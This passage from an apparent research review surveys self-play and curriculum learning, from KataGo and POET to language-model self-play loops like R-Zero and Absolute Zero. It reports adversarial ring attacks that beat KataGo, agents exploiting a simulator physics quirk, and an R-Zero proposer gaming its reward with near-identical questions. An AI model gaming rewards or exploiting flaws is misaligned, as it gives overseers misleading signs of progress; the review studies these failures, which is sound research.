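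Czarnecki and colleagues therefore suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at fairly low skill and narrows towards perfect play. They found this shape in samples of roughly 1,000 computer players per game, though their Go board was only 3 × 3. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human games from two online chess servers.

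### Pools and leagues

A learner can get past the wide part of the top by training against a pool of opponents with different styles. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the pool covers all the styles in one layer of the top, then anything that beats every member of the pool belongs to a higher layer. To test how large the pool has to be, they started with the weakest players in each sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled through the same strategies. Pools above a critical size, which varied between games, reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. A pool of 50 was enough in the human chess data, but no pool was large enough in an artificial game consisting only of cycles.

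The critical size shrinks near the top, where there are fewer styles to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, a suitable network design, or training on human games can start a learner higher up and so reduce the need for a pool. This may be why AlphaZero didn't need one.

One general method for using a pool is policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The algorithm plays all members of the pool against one another and uses the results to find a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of members that no member of the pool can beat on average. It then trains a new agent against that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats the process. On a pure ladder, the mixture is just the strongest member, so the method reduces to ordinary self-play.

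PSRO can also stall. In rock-paper-scissors, once the pool contains all three throws, its equilibrium is an equal mixture that no new agent can beat. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed training each useful member only against the members it already beats or draws with, to make it a stronger specialist. Training members on their weaknesses would be counterproductive in a game like rock-paper-scissors, since a rock that practises against paper becomes more like scissors. In two games about dividing limited resources, their method produced stronger pools than the alternatives. Ordinary self-play did worst when they judged only its final agent, but in one of the games it slightly outperformed two of the pool methods when they counted all its past versions as a pool.

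AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the exploiters as a way to cover more styles of play at the current level of skill. A league changes which parts of the game the learner has to face without changing the rules.

### Limits of the player and limits of the game

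When progress stops, the learner may have reached perfect play, or its network may be too small, its search too limited or its opponents too similar in style. Studies that vary the size of the learner can separate some of these causes, much as David Ackley proposed for artificial life.

Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Every training run improved and then levelled off. But the best result for a given amount of computing kept rising as computing increased, until it reached perfect play, which Jones confirmed with matches against a Hex program that plays perfectly on these boards. Many runs therefore levelled off below perfect play because of limits in the player rather than the game.

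At skill levels between random and perfect play, a player trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9 × 9 board, training to perfect play took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 13 × 13 board would need 7^4, or about 2,400, times as much computation, which would take most of a year on the same card. A slightly larger board with the same rules can therefore let self-play keep improving for much longer.

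Search and training can partly replace each other. Jones found that a player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search during a game to play equally well. But for any one network, the benefit of more search also levelled off eventually.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They define playing strength so that a player with twice the strength of its opponent scores two-thirds. Strength grew roughly as

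strength ∝ N^0.88 and strength ∝ C^0.55

where N is the number of network parameters, given ample training, and C is the training computation, given the best network size for it. Doubling the size of the network therefore gives an expected score of about 65% against the smaller one. In Connect Four, the trend broke only when the networks came within about ten Elo points of a perfect solver. In Pentago, it broke when they approached a nearly perfect benchmark player.

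A larger network doesn't always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros report that in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength first rose with network size and then fell. The Oware networks had not reached perfect play, since networks trained with different settings scored higher. Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to the structure of these games, in which many different openings lead to the same few endings, so those endings come up very often in training. The larger networks became better at these unimportant positions and worse at the early ones that decide the game. The limit in this case was the mix of positions that self-play produced, rather than the game or the size of the network.

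### What a high rating can hide

Nobody has a solver for Go on the full board, so ratings are the usual evidence of progress. Ratings come from games against particular opponents, and if those opponents all share a blind spot, the ratings will not reflect it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does, and is well ahead of any human in ordinary play. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes a July 2026 match in which the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that even with these advantages, Shin lost the first game badly before winning the match 2–1.

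Yet much weaker players can beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups, even when it examines ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

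Humans can easily learn to defend against this attack, and those who do beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats people. This cycle shows that KataGo was still far from perfect play despite its high rating.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, starts a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, they ran an arms race of nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they used a different type of neural network. The table shows how some of the attackers did. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

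| KataGo network | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race | Last attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
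| After the nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues think the remaining cause is probably self-play itself, because playing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to make a program explore.

The arms race is the most informative test of whether continued improvement depends on a changing environment. KataGo faced opponents that kept adapting to it, and its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. It learned to beat every past attacker. But each new attack used a slightly different ring, and the defence didn't carry over, even though people see little difference between the rings. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. So KataGo still had plenty to learn within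 the fixed game, and training against adapting opponents while keeping games from past rounds mostly taught it narrow defences.

According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, finding new attacks on the defended versions of KataGo took more computation than attacking an undefended one. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show how well current versions resist attack. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* quoted the former world champion Ke Jie as saying on a livestream that people can still beat the best programs by playing chaotically and "pretending to be stupid". His remark suggests that the weakness persists, but it isn't a test.

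### Hide-and-seek

In some games, the players run out of new strategies much sooner. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and the seekers for spotting them. At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, or rounds of the game, the hiders had learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. Roughly 75 million episodes later, the seekers began using ramps to climb over the walls. After about 10 million more, the hiders were locking the ramps in place, away from their shelter, before the seekers could move.

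The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which a quirk in the simulated physics made possible. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes too.

The published results show no further stage, most likely because the world contained only a few kinds of object and the hiders could lock them all, leaving the seekers with nothing to use. The opponents still adapted, but the fixed world no longer allowed a new counter-strategy. Even so, a long period without a major new strategy does not establish a plateau, since some 270 million episodes passed that way before the seekers began riding boxes.

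### A growing list of opponents

Core War, a programming game from 1984, leaves far more room to improve. Its players are short programs called warriors, which share the memory of a simulated computer and compete to crash one another. They can overwrite any part of the memory, including each other's code. In principle, a warrior can carry out any computation.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors. Each run starts with one warrior. In every round the model proposes changes to existing warriors, and the simulator tests the new versions in battles against the champions of earlier rounds. The best warrior becomes the next champion and joins the opponents for later rounds. The language model does not learn, so any progress accumulates in the warriors.

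The search within each round also preserves variety. It sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type. When Kumar and colleagues let all types compete for a single place instead, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 96.3% of the human programs, but the average specialist did so against only 27.9%. They then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human programs that had not been used to evolve them. The champions beat or drew with more of these programs as the rounds went on. One of the best warriors beat about 80% of human-written programs.

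Training against up to ten earlier champions, rather than just the latest, reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions, as the theory predicts. The number of cycles fell by 77%. Warriors still became more general when they faced only the latest champion, unlike the player in rock-paper-scissors, so Core War seems to have a strong ladder component. However, even these runs had a memory of past strategies, because the search in each round started from all the earlier champions.

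Independent runs converged in behaviour. Their champions increasingly did well or badly against the same human-written programs, although the champions' code remained as different as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Change within each run also slowed, partly because each new champion was a smaller share of the growing list of opponents. Kumar and colleagues estimate from the trend that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The runs therefore look more like a slow approach to one good all-round strategy than an endless series of new strategies.

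The experiment shows that a growing list of opponents can produce general skill under fixed rules, but a fixed set of equally varied opponents might have done as well with the same total amount of search. The later champions benefited from more rounds of search and more varied opponents than the specialists, each of which trained for one round against a single opponent.

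## Does inventing new environments prevent the plateau?

A program can become very good at Core War or Go and still play only that game. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that adaptive opponents are not enough, because no amount of coevolution on a fixed task will produce an artificial intelligence that can write poetry and invent mathematics. The environments have to change too, they argued, and eventually so does the reward function. In unsupervised environment design (UED), an algorithm changes the environments.

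### How a teacher picks levels

In UED, a level is the complete environment given by one choice θ of the simulator's open settings. The student is the agent in training. The teacher is whatever chooses the student's levels, and it can be a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a simple sampling rule.

Many teachers look for levels with high regret. Let U_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect on level θ, with later rewards counting for less, and let π*_θ be the best possible policy for that level. Then

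Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

The teacher usually cannot calculate this, because nobody knows the best policy for an interesting level. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed along with UED, uses its second agent, the antagonist, as a stand-in. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the estimate is

Regret ≈ antagonist's best score − student's average score

If the antagonist's best attempt at a maze scores 0.8 and the student averages 0.3, the teacher's reward is the difference, 0.5. When faster solutions score higher, the antagonist scores highest on easy levels, so the teacher gets the most reward from the easiest level that the student still fails.

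Dennis and colleagues tested their students on hard, hand-designed mazes that did not appear in training. PAIRED's students solved one of these mazes in 40% of attempts and another in 18%. Students with a teacher trained only to minimise their scores solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and students trained on random levels solved neither maze.

Training an antagonist takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, so many later teachers don't use one. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and replays them often. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept.

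*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) scores each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the student solves the level. This score does not involve the best policy. On a level where only reaching the goal earns a reward, p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The score is 0 when the student never solves the level (p = 0) or always solves it (p = 1), and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. This kind of curriculum stalls when the teacher can find only levels that the student always solves or never solves.

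### Stalling with plenty left to learn

In theory, if a regret-seeking teacher and its student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone, the student's regret on its worst level is as low as any policy can make it. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that this guarantee covers only the worst levels, and that learning on all the others may stop.

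Their example is a teacher that can choose between ordinary mazes and T-shaped corridors. In a corridor, the goal is at the left or right end, and the student cannot see which. The reward is 1 at the correct end and −1 at the wrong end, so a student that guesses averages 0. A policy given the goal's location would get 1, so the student's regret is 1, and practice cannot reduce it. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the regret there is also at most 0.9. The teacher therefore keeps choosing corridors, where the student has nothing more to learn, and ignores mazes that the student could still learn to solve.

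Beukman and colleagues reproduced this trap in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The teacher could show the student the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. When the answer is hidden, guessing earns about −9.7 on average and the best policy earns 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. Even with exact regret values, PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its student did badly when the answer was visible.

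Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, sets aside the levels with the highest regret once the student can't improve on them any further. It then trains the student on the remaining levels, while keeping its behaviour fixed in the situations the earlier levels produce. In the lever game, the student learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible. The researchers acknowledge that they designed their tests to include irreducible regret, and that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

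One reason is that practical teachers estimate regret poorly. Rutherford and colleagues showed this with 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, chosen so that the student's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. One common estimate, MaxMC, compares the highest score on a level so far with the score the student predicts. It had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. The other, positive value loss, measures how much better the student does than it predicted. It was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. Students therefore spent much of their training on levels they could already solve.

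Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), regularly tests the current student on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). Typically, half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. SFL outperformed PLR and ACCEL in four test domains. Regret worked well in settings simple enough for it to be calculated rather than estimated, so the problem was the estimates. But Beukman and colleagues expect the trap they identified to matter more as measures of regret improve.

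### Better scores and sturdier students

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of several new scores from that year. It notes that positive value loss favours levels where the student does better than expected, whereas the student usually does worse than expected on a hard level. Its score, maximised negative advantage, compares the best result the student expected during part of an attempt with the actual result of that part. A level that the student has never solved scores zero, which excludes most impossible levels.

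They also changed when the teacher builds a level. Their generator, DEGen, adds each part of a maze only as the student comes within sight of it, so the teacher gets more immediate feedback on which of its choices caused difficulty. They tested it on mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the student can walk around the door, so only a few require the key. SFL did poorly here, possibly because a success rate reflects only how attempts end. DEGen did best, and its lead grew when the training mazes were 17 × 17 or 21 × 21 instead of 13 × 13. However, training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and they compared the methods by number of student updates rather than by time.

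Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much training on it changes the student. If w_old and w_new are the network's weights before and after one small step of size α in the direction that most improves performance on the level, the improvement is approximately

‖w_new − w_old‖² / α

In unfamiliar mazes, PACE's students had a typical success rate of 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best alternative. After training on 15 × 15 mazes, they also solved 72.3% of 51 × 51 mazes. In Craftax, a survival game, PACE scored 0.694 and the best alternative 0.618, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Yuan and colleagues present the formula as motivation rather than an exact description of training. A level that depends on luck can also change the weights without the student learning anything.

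All of these methods try to improve the teacher, but the student can be the problem too. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles. In its most complex setting, PLR kept prioritizing levels with low learnability, and the students stopped improving. The network's weights had grown, its internal representations had become more alike, and its predictions no longer ranked outcomes well.

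Obando-Ceron and colleagues then limited the size of the weights and had the network predict a distribution over ranges of reward instead of a single number. Performance improved under PLR, SFL and ACCEL, with the same rules for choosing levels and the same amount of experience. They do not claim to have identified a single cause of the decline. But these students had stalled while new levels kept arriving, so a flat learning curve does not necessarily mean that the environments have run out.

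### POET's growing family of obstacle courses

The teachers above all train one student. POET instead maintains a population of environments, each paired with its own agent. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, describe how it starts with one trivial environment and one untrained agent, then keeps repeating these steps:

1. Mutation. At regular intervals, the algorithm makes random changes to environments whose agents perform well enough.
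2. Admission. It rejects new environments that are too easy or too hard for the current agents and adds only the most novel of the rest. When the population is full, the oldest environment moves to an archive, which the algorithm still consults when it judges novelty.
3. Training. Each agent practises in its own environment.
4. Transfer. At regular intervals, the algorithm tries copies of agents in one another's environments. If a copy does better than the resident agent, it takes over.

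The 2019 version trained two-legged walkers on courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground. Its designers found that transferring agents between courses was essential, because an agent sometimes learned a skill on one course that let it solve another where that course's own agent was stuck.

Enhanced POET changed how the algorithm judges novelty and builds courses. It treats a course as novel if the agents rank in a new order on it. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps. The original version described a course with a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights. In the enhanced version, a small neural network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the landscape can keep getting more detailed.

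Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new environments that a run created and solved. An environment counts only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent from the run so far, including archived ones, and an agent later solved it. The count therefore stops rising if the algorithm repeats old challenges or invents only impossible ones.

In five runs of each version, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET but was still rising in Enhanced POET when the runs ended at 60,000. Each Enhanced POET run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The count grew almost linearly in these runs, though slightly more slowly after iteration 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve before they can produce offspring.

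The main comparison changed several things at once, but two of the changes were also tested separately. With the old way of describing courses, the new measure of novelty produced the same variety and difficulty as the old one but needed 82% more computation. A stricter transfer rule also produced the same variety and difficulty, with 20% less computation. Neither change produced new kinds of course, so the richer description of the landscape probably explains most of the extra growth.

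Enhanced POET also solved courses that its own learning algorithm could not solve alone. Wang and colleagues took 15 courses from early, middle and late stages of the runs and trained new agents directly on each, using as much computation as POET had used. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that changed flat ground into the final course in steps of 2%. Both approaches solved some early courses but did much worse on the middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones. Training on the right sequence of other problems, which nobody had planned, evidently mattered.

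A rising count of solved courses can overstate growth in capability, because the agents tend to be specialists. POET may solve a hundred courses with a hundred agents, none of which can solve them all. The count could rise for a long time without any single agent becoming more general, as Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette define generality. Wang and colleagues also expect the count to level off eventually, when the walker's body cannot physically cross anything new.

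### When the settings run out

Learning could eventually stall because a teacher can choose only from the settings that people have provided, and a good enough student would exhaust them. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) proposes unsupervised environment design (UED) as a way to keep learning going, provided the design space is expressive enough.

The original POET appears to have run into this limit. Its teacher kept adapting to its agents, but it stopped producing new courses because the few numbers that described each course could represent only a few kinds of obstacle. Adapting to the agents was therefore not enough to keep the system going. Enhanced POET restarted progress with a larger space of possible courses, which was fixed from the start of the run. It never changes its simulator. Its landscape networks grow and keep bringing new parts of that fixed space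 within reach, much as the widening window does in Zhu and Van Roy's bandit.

A large number of settings does not guarantee a rich space. AdA trained on billions of task variants in a version of XLand, a simulated world of movable objects and simple physics, yet its novelty levelled off. This is only partial evidence that the space was exhausted, because AdA's network may have been too small, but many of the variants probably required skills the agent already had.

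Earle and Togelius (2024) write in *Autoverse* that they have yet to see any literally open-ended learning in such systems, and that learning generally plateaus at a rather low level. They suspect that poor environments are part of the cause, and that agents struggle to start learning when rewards are rare and depend on unusual sequences of actions.

Autoverse therefore evolves the rules of the game as well as the map. Each game is a grid of tiles with rules of the form "replace this pattern with that one". A mutation can alter either pattern or the reward for applying the rule. In the starting game, the player eats food and cannot walk through walls. A mutated rule might turn a wall into food whenever the player pushes against it, and the best strategy would then be to eat the walls. To give agents a start, Earle and Togelius had a search program solve the evolved games and trained a network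 to copy its solutions before reinforcement learning began.

In early results, agents that could see a game's rules scored 166 on average in unfamiliar games, while agents that could not scored 152, which suggests that the games differ in ways that affect how they should be played. However, results varied by about 16 points between runs in both groups. Most of the evolved games were also chaotic, with most of the grid changing at every step. Evolution favoured games in which the search program took a long time to find its best solution, and a search takes a long time in a game that almost never returns to the same position, even if there is little to learn.

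These experiments suggest that enlarging the space of games is much easier than enlarging the part worth learning, but they do not measure whether evolving rules delays a plateau. Autoverse is also limited because every game still consists of patterns of tiles on a grid.

### Environments written as code

Code can describe many more environments than a list of settings can. In *SPADE* (2026), a language model designs training environments and also learns from them. It writes them as programs because a program can express any environment a computer can simulate. An earlier system, OMNI-EPIC, also uses language models to generate code for an environment and for the condition that ends an attempt, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). A model of what people find interesting then keeps only the tasks that are both learnable and new.

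OMNI-EPIC was designed to generate individually interesting tasks. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, instead used generated levels to prepare one agent for the full game of Craftax. Their method looks for a level that the agent solves at least half the time, while mostly failing the levels already generated from it. A language model, Qwen3-235B, receives a description of that level and the agent's recent success rates, then describes a new level in words and writes the code for it. The agent spends 20% of its training in the real game and the rest in new and stored levels.

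One early level provided generous supplies and ready-made workstations to help the student learn to make iron armour. Once the student succeeded, the model wrote a version without them. The average success rate across the training levels stayed near 0.5, where learnability is highest.

After two billion steps, Mitsides and colleagues tested the students in 1,024 unfamiliar Craftax worlds. Their method scored 48.55 on average, and the best alternative scored 41.59. Its students made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second underground floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games and gnome archers in 11%, while students trained with the other methods never defeated either.

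Ordinary training in Craftax, with no curriculum, scored 41.59. PLR and SFL each add a teacher, but they did no better because the teacher could choose only among the random seeds that determine the terrain, and the terrain doesn't affect which skills the game requires.

Mitsides and colleagues then removed or weakened parts of their method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Mean score in Craftax |
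|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Random choice of the level to build on | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model may set goals but not alter the world | 42.82 |
| No curriculum | 41.59 |
| Model receives no information about the student | 41.12 |

The last row gives the most direct evidence on whether new environments are enough. Without information about the student, the model kept inventing new levels, but the student did no better than with ordinary training. The new levels helped only when the model could fit them to the student's progress. Choosing the starting level at random lowered average performance only slightly, but the student then almost never defeated the gnomes.

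Generating environments as code raised the limit on the student's progress in Craftax but did not remove it. The generated programs can change the map, the supplies and the combat formulas, but they run on Craftax's own engine and cannot add new physical laws. Scores also fell as the language model got smaller. The test used a fixed game and a fixed amount of training, so it shows that the student got further in two billion steps, but not whether it would have kept improving.

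A third limit is the learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. If a level's outcome depends on a coin toss, the student will always solve it about half the time. The score then stays near its maximum of 0.25, so the teacher keeps choosing the level even though the student can't learn anything from it. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero for the coin toss. Their levels mostly depend on skill, so this problem affects them less.

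A more capable environment-builder does not solve these problems by itself. *EnvOpt* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, repeatedly generate training environments for a language model with four billion parameters. The small model's average score on three tests of agents fell from 22.08% before training to 20.34% after it. Its score rose from 8.93% to 13.69% on one test but fell from 31.89% to 21.58% on another. Two large fixed collections of environments brought little or no average gain for models of any size, even with about three times as many tasks as EnvOpt's method used. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), by contrast, had a coding agent adjust the difficulty of 3D worlds to the learner's performance, and credits this feedback with preventing training from levelling off.

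## Why does self-play by language models plateau, and what restarts it?

Language models can also train on exercises that need no simulator. In R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025), one copy of a model makes up mathematics questions and another tries to answer them. No human writes the questions or marks the answers. Test scores rise for a few rounds, level off and then usually fall.

### Proposer, solver and verifier

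Such systems have three roles. The proposer sets tasks, the solver attempts them and the verifier judges the attempts. In R-Zero the proposer and solver start as identical copies of one model, and the verifier is simply a vote among the solver's own answers. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the proposer. It writes a batch of questions, and the solver answers each one several times. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the batch.
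2. Choose the exercises. The trained proposer writes a large set of questions, and the program keeps those with a middling p, for example between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Train the solver. It earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority answer and 0 for any other.

The proposer earns the full reward of 1 when four of the solver's eight answers agree (p = 0.5), 0.5 when six agree, and nothing when all eight do. The reward peaks at the same point as the learnability score p(1 − p), but here p measures how often the answers agree rather than how often they are correct. If the solver makes the same mistake eight times, the proposer earns nothing, as if the solver had mastered the question. A badly worded question that splits the answers evenly earns the full reward.

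Absolute Zero, which Zhao and others introduced in the same year, replaces the vote with a computer. One model both writes and solves small programming tasks, of which there are three kinds:

- Deduction: predict the output of a given program for a given input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes a given program produce a given output.
- Induction: write a program that fits a set of example inputs and outputs.

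Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so the solver does not learn from false labels. But the tasks can still be worthless. Liu and colleagues note that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to drift towards programs that return their input unchanged.

### Fifteen rounds

Many studies of these loops stop after three to five rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran several of them for 15, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters. They also measured how much new material each round contained, which they call the learnable information gain. To calculate it, they train a very small language model on the previous round's questions and answers. They then compare how well it predicts those texts with how well it predicts the new ones:

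C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

Here D_t is the set of questions and answers from round t, and ℓ is the small model's average prediction error per token (a word or part of a word). If the error is 1.0 on the old texts and 1.3 on the new ones, the gain is 0.3. A gain of zero means the new texts are no harder for the small model to predict than the old ones.

The formula measures less than its name suggests. The small model would also predict meaningless text poorly, so such text would produce a high gain, even though its epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed, would be close to zero. The formula also compares each round only with the one before it, so a loop that alternated between two sets of questions would show a gain every time.

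In the simplest loop, the gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Wang and colleagues date the decline to round 9, but accuracy had already dropped to 38.3% in round 8. They once call this run R-Zero, but their appendix describes it as a bare version of the loop that checked answers against the truth instead of a vote. R-Zero itself lasted longer, as did four other methods. STaR trains a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and SPIN trains a model to tell human answers from its own. R-Diverse is a version of R-Zero with stronger penalties for repetition.

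| Method | Best round | Accuracy in best round | Accuracy in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest loop | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| STaR | 9 | 45.4% | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

Only the trends in this table are informative. The untrained model scores 68% on problems from the same collection in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, so the long runs must have used a harder test or stricter scoring.

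The solver's range shrank along with its accuracy, so it was not trading variety for reliability. Given eight attempts at each problem, the solver in the simplest loop solved 75.4% of problems at least once in round 4 and 55.6% in round 15. The average number of different correct methods it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues found the same order with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with programming tasks. Stopping each run after two low readings in a row gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% in round 15. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved did slightly better, at 47.0%. The new measure is therefore useful mainly when there are no marked problems to test on. Its timing alone does not prove that a lack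 of new material causes the decline.

### Rising rewards and three proposed requirements

Liu and colleagues looked for the same problem in Absolute Zero. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, for nine rounds and estimated the epiplexity of each round's tasks. On abduction tasks, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Epiplexity was about 49,000 bits in the first and last rounds, with jumps to over 160,000 in between. On induction tasks, epiplexity switched back and forth between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits.

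They conclude that rewards can improve while the amount left to learn does not. The warning is reasonable, but the jumps may come partly from how the amount left to learn is estimated. Every induction estimate lies near one of two levels. The method uses whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so switching passes could produce a jump even if the tasks had barely changed.

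The proposer's reward on abduction tasks also fell, from −0.15 to −0.46, although Liu and colleagues describe rewards as generally rising. A proposer's reward should fall when the proposer can no longer find tasks that its solver struggles with.

Liu and colleagues propose three requirements for lasting improvement:

- Asymmetry between the roles. Setting and checking tasks has to be easier than solving them. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, while recovering them from the product is hard. A model can then set itself problems that it cannot yet solve. As the solver improves, its new skill also has to reach the proposer and verifier, or they will fall behind.
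- Growing capacity. A network of fixed size with a fixed limit on the length of its reasoning can absorb only so much, so one or both must increase over time.
- Outside information. All three roles draw on what one model already knows. The system should therefore look for documents that suit the solver's current weaknesses. A fixed collection would eventually turn into repeated practice on the same material.

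The nine-round experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't test these proposed solutions. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained solvers with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same sets of tasks. The structure they measured increased with solver size and then decreased, which they attribute to large models memorising the tasks. Adding parameters to meet the capacity requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will extract more from its own exercises.

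### Four explanations for the stall

One explanation is reward hacking, in which the proposer learns to earn its reward without setting useful questions. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted R-Zero's questions into 128 topics and found 951 in one topic, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of these asked for the smallest number that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

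Yet R-Zero's proposer isn't always good at earning its reward. With a four-billion-parameter model, Dineen and colleagues found that the solver's average score on new questions rose from 0.50 in the first round to 0.86 in the second. In their version of the reward, a question with a score of 0.86 earns nothing. With an eight-billion-parameter proposer, only 6.4% of the questions were of suitable difficulty by the fifth round. This looks more like a proposer that failed to keep up with its solver than one that had found a trick for earning reward.

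The second explanation is wrong labels. A majority vote helps only when the solver is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the solver answers it three times independently. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so training on the vote reinforces mistakes. Dineen and colleagues found that the share of generated questions with correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last.

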